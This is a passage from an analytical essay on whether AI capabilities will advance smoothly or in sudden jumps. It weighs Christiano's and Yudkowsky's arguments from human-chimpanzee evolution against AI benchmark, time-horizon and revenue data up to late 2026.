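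This reasoning is more convincing for teaching than for copying. An ape that copies a skill gets the extra food itself, so selection can favour good copiers even if it doesn't act on benefits to the group. Herrmann and colleagues also found that the gap between chimpanzees and small children was widest in copying. The difference between group and individual benefits therefore doesn't explain why chimpanzees learn so little from demonstrations.

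Christiano infers that AI progress will look different from evolution because the selection target is different. Selection usually changes the quantity it rewards gradually, but other quantities can change abruptly. Developers will reward usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise smoothly. If the ability to reason about anything is very helpful, developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it, and it will appear early, in systems that are still weak. AI Impacts described the biological equivalent, a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain that does human things somewhat worse.

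### A toy example

The effect of the selection target is easiest to see in a made-up animal that has 10 units of effort to divide between foraging, *F*, and learning from others, *C*. Let *K* be the amount of knowledge available to copy. The animal's fitness is

*F* + *K* × *C*

and its technology is *K* × *C*. When *K* is below 1, a unit of effort brings more fitness if it goes into foraging, so selection favours animals that do no cultural learning at all. When *K* is above 1, selection favours animals that do nothing else. A breeder who cared only about technology would put all the effort into learning at any value of *K*.

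| Knowledge to copy (*K*) | Effort on learning under natural selection (*C*) | Fitness | Technology under natural selection | Technology under the breeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Between the first row and the last, fitness rises from 10 to 11, while technology under natural selection rises from 0 to 11. An observer who saw only the technology would think the animal's abilities had changed dramatically. The breeder would have seen technology rise from 5 to 11, in proportion to the available knowledge.

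The jump depends partly on assuming that every unit of learning is as valuable as the last. If learning has diminishing returns, selection favours a mixture of the two activities. Suppose technology is *K* × √(10*C*) instead. As *K* rises from 0.5 to 1.1, technology under natural selection then rises smoothly from about 1.3 to 6.1. This is almost a fivefold increase, while the breeder's technology again goes from 5 to 11, so the choice of target matters even without a jump. This version looks more like the archaeological record, in which hominins made simple tools for more than two million years before complexity rose well above the baseline.

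The example also treats *K* as something that comes from outside, but animals that learn from one another may add to the knowledge available to the next generation. A breeder who favoured learning early on might start this process sooner, but knowledge could still pass the point where animals add to it faster than they forget it. Rewarding the right thing therefore removes one cause of sudden change, but not the kind of tipping point that Yudkowsky and Soares compare to a nuclear chain reaction.

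### How much one case can prove

Christiano also gives a probabilistic argument for limiting what we infer from the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The difference looks very unlike the usual pattern of technological progress, which might mean that intelligence is unlike other technologies, or only that natural selection works differently from engineering. The more plausible the second explanation was in advance, the less the human case can support the first.

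Let *p* be the prior probability that selection was so indifferent to technology that a jump would have occurred even if intelligence is an ordinary technology. The chance of seeing a jump is then at least *p* if intelligence is ordinary, and at most 1 if it naturally advances in jumps. So seeing the jump multiplies the odds that intelligence naturally advances in jumps by at most 1/*p*.

Someone who initially gives that idea a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4) and sets *p* at 50% should end up no higher than 33%. If *p* is 10%, the limit is 71%. So the human case could still be strong evidence for anyone who finds Christiano's explanation unlikely.

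Yudkowsky does find it unlikely, arguing that a theory built to explain away the few cases that contradict it often deserves a low prior probability. A low prior seems wrong for the claim that natural selection did not reward engineering, which biologists would accept without having heard of AI. But *p* must also cover the claim that selection's indifference to engineering was enough to produce a jump. If the two claims have probabilities of 90% and 50%, *p* is 45%, and the human case can slightly more than double the odds.

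### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay passage by passage, and the two then debated it in writing (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano had written that chimpanzees are nearly useless because nothing optimised them to be useful. Yudkowsky replied that they are nearly useless because their intelligence is not general. Building a nuclear power plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no animal's ancestors ever dealt with, and selection could not have prepared a species for each of these subjects separately. Humans needed new ways of thinking to build one, but they managed it without new brains because the abilities that had helped them chip hand-axes, make water pouches and outwit one another also worked on unfamiliar problems.

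He therefore thinks the selection target is partly irrelevant. Selection adds only a limited number of genetic changes, yet humans gained a huge range of abilities that chimpanzees lack. So some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must make an animal capable in many subjects at once, whatever traits selection favored. If one such change to a mind is possible, AI developers might find another.

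Christiano can accept most of this, since he argues that simple changes to a chimpanzee might make it far better at technology. The disagreement is about whether anyone who had wanted technology from the beginning would have left those changes until so late. In the toy example, moving effort from foraging to learning gives the animal much more technology. Natural selection doesn't favor that change until *K* reaches 1, but someone seeking technology would make it earlier. So even if a small change would have a large effect, it doesn't follow that developers will make it suddenly.

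Yudkowsky next objects to the idea that a slightly worse mind must have nearly the same effect on the world. He argues that an earlier system might contain 19 of the 20 crucial insights and still have far less than 95% of the ability. He writes that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the environmental impact. He also asks where to find a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value, or an ape that drives a car with only ten times as many accidents as a person.

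The driving example is good, because driving depends more on seeing and moving than on abstract thought. The Amazon example is weaker, because a company whose product is only slightly better than its competitors' can still win most of a market. The 95% is an intuitive estimate, since nobody can measure how much of a mind's design two species share.

Comparing humans with chimpanzees also leaves out every species that came between them. *Homo erectus* had a brain of intermediate size and lived from Africa to Java, a far wider range than any other ape had reached. Yudkowsky calls *Homo erectus* a "slightly worse human" to mock the idea that the existence of a precursor is reassuring. He has a point about technology, because *Homo erectus* existed for over a million years without building anything like a city. But its intermediate intelligence does seem to have given it an intermediate geographic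 range.

He agrees with Christiano that generality should develop somewhat differently if people are aiming for it, since neither humans nor chimpanzees were selected for generality as such. He also concedes that the first general AI will very plausibly be simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But he denies that such an AI would stay weak for years, because developers could give it a hundred times as much computing power, and it might already have skills that early hominins lacked, such as writing code or doing exact arithmetic.

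So even if aiming for generality makes it appear early in a weak form, that does not determine how long it takes to become strong. Yudkowsky calls the rest of Christiano's case an argument from ignorance that assumes smooth progress by default and then lists ways the human exception might not apply. He wants an account of how much return each increase in effort brought in evolution, and how that relation would change when people build AI. His criticism is fair against anyone who thinks the selection-target objection alone proves smooth progress. But someone who uses the objection to answer the evolution analogy only needs to show that the analogy is unreliable.

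### Christiano's answers

In the discussion that followed, Christiano said he had no strong view about precursors that contain 90% of a technology. His claim is about what earlier systems can do. If an AI could improve itself explosively in a day, he would expect a system built years earlier to have been able to do so in a month, so the earlier system would have done it first. Yudkowsky's examples of similar designs with different effects do not directly contradict this.

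Christiano also accepts that single projects can go suddenly from failure to success, such as when a researcher learns a training trick that everybody else already uses. He doesn't expect this among the best systems in a field, because their developers have already made the easy improvements. An industry that has invested trillions should have fewer easy improvements left than a small group working on a board game. He attributes much of DeepMind's sudden progress at Go to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had built the best systems. If total spending on AI rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year, he says, his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's.

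Christiano expects AI to speed up AI research gradually. At some point people and AI systems together will make progress twice as fast as people could alone, then perhaps twice as fast again after another six months, and again three months after that. If the intervals keep halving, all the later doublings will fit into the year after the first. The process could therefore still end very quickly, but AI would visibly change the world before then.

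He drew his own comparison with evolution, saying the natural prediction is that cultural change will overtake biological evolution when the two are equally fast. He thought it would be strange to predict that cultural change will be infinitely fast at that point. Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history cultural change had overtaken biological evolution, and neither gave a date.

Stone tools and skulls give a rough idea of when evolution was selecting most closely for what humans value. This was probably more than 300,000 years ago, when tools and brains were both changing, because brains have changed comparatively little since. The evidence is compatible with a gradual crossover, but it is too coarse to show whether the crossover took ten thousand years or several hundred thousand.

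Yudkowsky still doubted that heavy investment would prevent surprises. The first atomic pile used a tiny part of the world's military research budget, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane used a tiny part of what people spent on travelling machines. A field can receive a trillion dollars while the design that matters most gets very little of it. He described the alternative as a world without secrets, where many competitors already know which path leads to powerful AI and are investing in it.

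This makes the selection target relevant again, because investors might be no better than natural selection was at rewarding the crucial trait. In another conversation that November, Yudkowsky imagined an investor who wants fast animals. He pointed out that humans were not the fastest creatures on Earth even a thousand years ago. An investor who knew exactly which species had succeeded up to then would still have put money into cheetahs or looked enviously at falcons. Human intelligence produced greater speed only after people had accumulated enough of it to build machines, and by then they dominated the planet.

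Christiano replied that speed was the wrong measure. An AI that can help design robots is valuable even if it would make a poor robot itself, and he expected mediocre AI to be useful for research years before any AI could take over the world. By the same reasoning, the investor in the cheetah story should have hired humans to breed cheetahs. This reply depends on partial intelligence already being valuable for some job that investors care about. Yudkowsky expects the important ability, which he calls the "core of generality", to be useless at every job until it is nearly complete.

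Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet that would settle the matter before powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky's view allowed for years of profitable but shallow AI before a sudden change, so ordinary gradual progress would not refute it. Christiano thought a theory that made so few early predictions should not get credit for foreseeing events. Each believed that the previous few years of AI supported his own view.

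### Why chimpanzees have so little culture

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examined Christiano's objection in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He concentrates on culture, because scientists and engineers mostly build on what other people know, and because it is easier to imagine a primitive form of culture than a primitive form of science. He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general and social skills but lack skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He considers three reasons why, and estimates how likely each is to be the most important:

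| Explanation | Ngo's estimate |
|---|---|
| Advanced cultural skills are not very useful to a species whose other mental skills are below human level | 40% |
| They would be useful, but selection does not directly favour them | 45% |
| They are too complex to evolve in such a species | 15% |

Only the second explanation supports Christiano. If the first is right, culture suddenly becomes worthwhile once memory, attention or social skills are good enough, and AI might also become much more capable once its other skills reach a certain level. The third also favours a jump, because skills that had been out of reach might come quickly once their prerequisites were in place. By Ngo's estimates, which he stresses are very rough, these two explanations have a combined probability of 55%.

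He supports the first explanation with research on transmission fidelity, which he credits to Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland. Suppose that one individual copies a skill from another, a third copies from the second, and so on until somebody gets it wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of attempts, including the one that fails, is

1/(1 − *p*)

That gives 10 attempts at a fidelity of 90%, 20 at 95%, and 40 at 97.5%. Each halving of the errors makes a skill last twice as long, so a small improvement in copying can give more individuals the chance to improve the skill or combine it with another.

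But a sudden gain in one skill does not imply a sudden gain in culture as a whole. Catching a fish is easier to learn than building a house, so different skills become worth learning at different levels of ability, and many small jumps could add up to what looks like smooth growth. Ngo accepted this point when a reader raised it, though he thought fidelity would matter more for cumulative culture, where some skills depend on others. If a technique has ten steps and each is copied independently, somebody with 90% fidelity gets the whole technique right 35% of the time, and somebody with 95% fidelity gets it right 60% of the time. That improvement is larger than the improvement on a single step, but it is still not a jump.

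Ngo has a good objection to the second explanation too. Language and teaching require a partner, and they also require listeners to trust speakers, which makes these behaviours harder to select for. But other kinds of helpful behaviour have evolved despite similar obstacles, often by starting among relatives. Chimpanzees do sometimes help one another, so it is odd that they did not develop the even more useful habit of sharing knowledge.

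Later findings, such as the Zambian chimpanzees' success in learning from trained companions, suggest that chimpanzees are less deficient than Ngo supposed. If these findings hold up, at least some culture benefits an animal with a chimpanzee's abilities, which is evidence against a strict version of the first explanation. Chimpanzees might still benefit only from simple culture and gain little from language or deliberate teaching.

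### Breeding animals for brains and learning

Ngo gives weight to the second explanation because of a thought experiment. He finds it quite plausible that chimpanzees would acquire useful cultural skills if people bred them for culture for a few thousand years. At about 25 years per generation, 2,500 years is only 100 generations. Nobody has tried anything like this, but biologists have bred animals with shorter lives for related traits.

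Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. In 2013 they reported a difference of about 9% in relative brain size after two generations. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones on a test that required telling two objects from four. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected directly for learning in fruit flies. They offered flies orange and pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Later they offered both jellies without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the one that had not been bitter. Within about 15 generations, the flies became better at learning and remembering which jelly to avoid. In a later experiment, larvae from these lines competed less successfully for scarce food.

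Both experiments support the idea that selection can quickly improve a mental ability it had previously left alone. They also suggest that natural selection had left the ability alone because improving it reduced fitness, as in the toy example when *K* is below 1. A breeder can select for better learning even if the animals then need more food or have fewer offspring, but natural selection favours animals without those disadvantages.

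Fox breeding provides evidence about traits that nobody selected for. Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness in Siberia in 1959. Brian Hare and colleagues reported in 2005 that kits from this population followed human pointing about as well as dog puppies did, and better than kits from foxes not bred for tameness. The breeders had not selected for this skill. The tame foxes may have had it only because they were less afraid of people and paid more attention to them. Christiano could cite this as a case where a trait changed quickly without being selected for, and Yudkowsky could cite it as a case where a change made for one purpose also brought another ability.

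None of these animals acquired cumulative culture, and slightly better counting in fish is far from the ability to teach. The experiments can show that a breeder gets results sooner than natural selection, but not whether a breeder aiming for technology would make steady progress all the way or meet a threshold later, which is what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about. Testing that would require animals much closer to the supposed threshold and far more generations than any laboratory has bred.

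### Would AI developers overlook something simple?

Ngo's other criticism is that people may miss simple improvements too. If evolution's long delay produced a sudden advance in hominins, a long delay by researchers could do the same in AI. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, much of the field neglected neural networks, which later became the dominant approach. Ngo also suspects that an observer who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted that it could be hugely valuable to chimpanzees. Overall, he gives only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI.

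Christiano could answer that large discontinuities are rare in other technologies, even though researchers in those fields also overlook good ideas. Ngo thinks AI may be an exception because programs do much of the design work. Researchers choose a neural network's general structure and how to train it, but an automatic process sets its billions of internal numbers. Researchers do not understand most of the result, so they may have poor intuitions about which high-level changes would help.

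More computing power might also make late discoveries more dramatic. If an insight substitutes for computing power, it matters less as computers improve. An idea worth 100 units of computing doubles the performance of a project that has 100 units, but adds only 1% for a project with 10,000. If the insight instead makes every unit ten times as effective, the larger project gains much more in absolute terms. But a tenfold gain is always the same size when measured in years along an exponential trend. Delay would make the discontinuity larger only if the insight multiplied performance by more when more computing power was available. Ngo thinks the field has been moving towards insights that make better use of computing power, but he is very unsure.

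His last reason is that developers may not reward usefulness at all. Training requires a measurable goal, and usefulness is hard to measure. Developers may instead train AI on measurable tasks that seem to need intelligence and hope the skills carry over to other work, as they did with GPT-3, a language model that learned by predicting text. Usefulness would then be a side effect of training, as technology was a side effect of selection among apes, and it might change just as abruptly.

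Christiano can partly answer this by distinguishing between one AI system and the whole field. Training rewards accurate predictions, but developers can compare several finished systems and continue with the most useful. They have much less control over what happens between one system and the next. His answer therefore works better if developers build and test many systems of gradually increasing ability than if they wait a long time and then train a much larger one.

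Ngo also mentions a reason to expect smooth progress in AI that does not apply to evolution. A wild animal has to do everything it needs to survive, so a brilliant ape that could not find food would die. An AI can be valuable despite large gaps in its abilities, because people can do the parts of a job that it cannot. Partial intelligence should therefore become useful earlier in AI development than it did in evolution.

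Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, objected that the important difference between evolution and humans is what they reward, whereas Ngo was comparing how well they optimise. Even if developers were as blind as natural selection, Shah would expect gradual progress as long as they kept choosing the more useful systems. His example was a physicist who learns abstract algebra quickly after years of doing mathematics for physics. The physicist's ability in algebra jumps, but it was not a mistake to wait, because the goal had always been physics. Shah also doubted that poor optimisers produce more jumps, since deep understanding can lead to sudden advances, as it did with nuclear weapons.

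Ngo replied that the two descriptions are roughly equivalent. Culture eventually improved fitness greatly, so one can say either that evolution was not selecting for culture or that it was bad at selecting for fitness. Shah then asked whether a monkey with a little more culture would have had more offspring. If not, selection was working normally, and there was no mistake for humans to repeat. The guppies and flies show that greater mental ability can be a disadvantage, but not that this was true of culture in monkeys.

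Ngo and Shah tried to isolate their disagreement by imagining people who breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting the monkeys' progress to be about as abrupt as human progress was. Shah expected it to be much smoother, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. That condition also matters for AI. Developers have an advantage over natural selection because they can look at humans to see which abilities to aim for. But as Ngo points out, people have always had that example and still understand little about how human intelligence works.

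## Language models from GPT-3 to 2026

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about apes because they disagreed about AI research. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and companies have since built most of their leading AI systems on language models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Many researchers dispute that, but we can now compare six years of models with what Christiano and Yudkowsky each expected.

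### What each view leads one to expect

If Christiano is right that usefulness rises smoothly because developers reward it, customers should pay for general-purpose systems long before those systems match human abilities. Each model should be somewhat better than the last, and no developer should stay far ahead of its rivals for long. If Yudkowsky is right that the crucial ability does little until it is nearly complete, the precursors of a general system should have little effect on the world until one system becomes far more capable than the rest.

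A large AI industry is compatible with both views, though, because Yudkowsky allowed for years of profitable but shallow AI. It favours Christiano's view only if customers are paying for generality itself, meaning one system's ability to do many unfamiliar jobs.

Companies went on to build systems with more uneven abilities than either of them had described. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. Yet the same model did badly on puzzle games that ordinary people can work out for themselves. Such a system is hard to place on a scale from chimpanzee to human.

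In 2018, AI Impacts considered whether uneven abilities could cause jumps in progress. A system can replace a worker only once it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will probably be far better than people at some parts. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe in all circumstances, they might notice bicycles much better than human drivers do, so replacing drivers would suddenly improve bicycle safety. AI Impacts doubted that this happens often, because the same argument would predict a jump whenever one process replaces another, and because people can usually use a new technology for part of a job first. So far, people have mostly used language models for parts of jobs, as assistants.

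### The ape-human difference in computing power

The human brain has about 3.3 times the volume of a chimpanzee's. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 3.3 in about nine months.

This treats brain volume as training compute. If volume corresponds to the number of parameters instead, the interval is longer. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, and developers usually increase both together, so a model three times as large needs nine or ten times the compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

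Brain volume may not correspond to either quantity. Parameters are more like the connections between neurons than like brain tissue, and many recent models use only some of their parameters for each word they produce. A larger brain also doesn't automatically get more experience. If a human childhood gives about twice as much time for learning as a chimpanzee's, tripling the brain would correspond to a sixfold increase in compute, or 13 months of growth. Hominin brains also changed in organisation, but these conversions count only size.

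Still, the conversions give a difference of only one or two years, so AI could cover it on its existing trend. Six years of fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by more than 15,000, or about four successive tenfold increases, so one tenfold increase looks no more special in compute than it did in parameters. Someone who believes in a single threshold can fairly reply that only one of the increases has to cross it, but they then have to give up the idea that tripling a brain is generally enough.

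### Emergent abilities

In 2022, some researchers thought they had found sudden gains at particular model sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, collected examples of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. For example, small versions of GPT-3 failed nearly every problem in a test of simple arithmetic, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

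Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced most of these jumps. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability *p*^5:

| Accuracy on each digit | Accuracy on the whole answer |
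|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

Steady improvement in the first column appears in the second as no progress followed by a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement became smooth and predictable. On a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer.

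They did not rule out sudden emergence, and later work suggests that a few abilities do emerge suddenly. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The choice of scoring method therefore explains many of the jumps reported in 2022, but probably not all.

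The same question applies to the comparison with apes. A Moon landing is all-or-nothing, like a five-digit sum marked right or wrong, because a single fatal fault makes it fail. A species that slowly became more reliable at each of the thousands of steps would have no landings for a very long time and then several within a few years. But all-or-nothing scores are sometimes the ones that matter. A company that wants an AI to run its accounts unsupervised has little use for accounts that are nearly right, so smooth improvement on each step can suddenly change what people can safely delegate.

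### Two broad measures

Individual tests run out of difficult questions as models improve, so researchers also use measures that cover a longer period. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests in its Capabilities Index. These are scores for four models that were at or near the frontier when they came out:

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
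| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. At that earlier rate, the 41-point gain from GPT-4 to Astra would have taken a little over five years instead of three and a half. The acceleration therefore saved less than two years, and that gain was spread over many models.

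Astra was close to the trend. Using data up to 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, Epoch estimated the recent rate at 14 points a year. At that rate, the 17-point gain from GPT-5 to Astra would have taken nearly 15 months, and it took about 13. By AI Impacts' method, this is a discontinuity of less than two months.

The index has no natural unit, so a rise from 150 to 160 may not reflect the same gain in ability as a rise from 130 to 140. The index also depends on which tests Epoch includes, and these are mostly tasks that a computer can set and mark. An ability that appeared suddenly but affected few of these tests would barely change the index.

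METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, then fits a curve to each AI system's chance of success as the tasks get longer. The system's "time horizon" is the task length, in expert time, at which it succeeds half the time. This was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

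According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 on the original set of tasks. On the newer set, the doubling time was 131 days (about 7-fold growth a year) if the trend starts in 2023, and 89 days (about 17-fold) if it starts in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, by which time this training will already take up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

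The slope gets steeper here too, without a clear break at any one model. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, horizons doubled nearly eight times in 35 months. At the old rate that would have taken about 54 months, so horizons are about 19 months ahead of the old trend.

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, and it reported only "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in early 2026. Its test set has few tasks that long, and when the January update came out, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. Once a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, its horizon lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose a model has odds of success of four to one on 12-hour tasks. If the odds halve each time the task doubles in length, the horizon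 is 48 hours. If they fall by only a third, it is about 128 hours.

Actual estimates have already changed for reasons like this. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. This measure could therefore miss a jump in the second half of 2026, and an apparent jump could be an artefact.

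Both measures also show a problem with defining discontinuities in years of progress. In a field that moves this fast, even a dramatically better model is very unlikely to be a ten-year jump. At 14 points a year, such a jump would be 140 points on Epoch's index, more than three times the entire rise since GPT-4. With a doubling time of seven months, it would make a time horizon about 145,000 times longer, so GPT-5's successor would have had to complete tasks that take a person more than 250 years of full-time work. The absence of a ten-year discontinuity since GPT-3 is therefore weak evidence that progress will stay smooth.

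### ARC-AGI-3

The sharpest rise of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a few permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number people needed on their first attempt, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as they did. The table gives scores on the "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize does not publish.

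| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called it "a meaningful step change", according to Live Science.

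Astra's result was hardly a jump by the formal definition. A straight line from the March score to Opus 5's reaches about 40% by early September, so Astra was roughly three months ahead of that line. An exponential curve through the same two points reaches more than 100%, so Astra was behind that curve. But two scores four months apart don't establish a useful trend, and the first was almost zero, a kind of starting point that AI Impacts disregards.

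Epoch's index, which is older and broader, did not jump at the same time. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Astra a score of 53 on another index that combines many tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched that score within a month. A single company can also seem to leap when the field does not. Argon scored 23 points more than Google's last large model, released over seven months earlier, but only 12 more than a smaller Google model released in between.

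Some of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 may come from practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. The improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 did well on games with familiar rules, but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in an unusual way. ARC Prize credits stronger logical reasoning, which is compatible with practice having helped too.

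The software around the model matters even more. This software, called a "harness", passes each screen to the model and controls what information the model keeps from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a Standard harness, which carries forward the notes a model saves, and a Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which treats different companies' models alike, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. If ARC Prize changed the Standard harness between March and September, some of the rise in the table is also due to that change.

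Older models gained from better harnesses too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 13% on the public games with ARC Prize's harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI turned on two settings that kept the reasoning and condensed it, the score rose to 38%. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted such settings as fair as long as every customer can use them and they weren't designed for the test.

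In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further with a harness that Chollet's rule might exclude. The harness has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. They report 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99% for a combination of Anthropic's models. ARC Prize has not verified these results, and the researchers reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have gone from 13% to 95% with no change to its parameters.

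Memory and a good method made most of the difference between the two scores, though the models also needed enough ability to use the method, since each had to write and correct a program for a game it had never seen. Someone who saw only the scores would probably infer a far more intelligent model. The evolutionary argument is open to the same mistake, because one might infer a better brain from the difference between a stone flake and a steel knife.

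### Astra without written reasoning

Another result for Astra is a better candidate for a jump, because it can be compared with an earlier trend. Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them solve a problem in many small steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well Astra does when it has to answer immediately ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). The researchers tested Astra on 37 sets of problems and estimated how long a human would need for the tasks that it gets right half the time.

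They had already published a forecast, based on models from 2019 to April 2026, that this horizon would exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They estimate that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using mathematics alone. If 30 minutes is right, Astra reached in 2026 the horizon projected for about 2030, a discontinuity of three or four years. The gains were clearest on tasks where each step depends on the one before.

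The estimate is imprecise because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets, which makes the fitted curve less reliable. The full range runs from 8 minutes to an hour, and at the low end Astra would be only a year or two ahead of the forecast. But the result bears on the first link in the argument, the cognitive return, more directly than sales or puzzle scores do, because the model works without notes or a harness. Although the lead is less than ten years, this is the best evidence in this record that a single model can depart sharply from a trend in how much it can work out unaided.

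### Revenue and adoption

Revenue is a rough measure of whether people find AI useful before it can do everything humans can. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The Business Times reported that it had passed $40 billion by August 2026. Both increases are consistent with revenue roughly tripling each year.

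In late September, Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gave a much higher figure, from unnamed sources. If it is accurate and counts the same thing, OpenAI gained about six months' worth of growth in under seven weeks, but the two reports may define revenue differently.

The record supports Christiano's expectation that general-purpose systems would sell while they still had obvious gaps. Customers use the same models to write programs, draft contracts and answer medical questions, so they are partly paying for breadth. Yudkowsky can answer that these systems still lack the core of generality, and that their sales are no evidence of what will happen when one acquires it. But as these systems learn to do more kinds of work without that core, fewer abilities are left for it to explain.

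Sales also overstate how much has changed. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Companies may be buying AI in the hope of future benefits, or using it in ways that help workers without showing up in profits.

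Even $70 billion is less than a tenth of one percent of world output. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, let alone in one, so Christiano's prediction about it remains untested. We also cannot tell from the record whether AI will grow smoothly through the human level, unless Brockman is right that it has just done so. If he is right, the first AGI followed several years of widely sold and steadily improving products, which is much closer to Christiano's picture than to Yudkowsky's.

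### How often do technologies jump?

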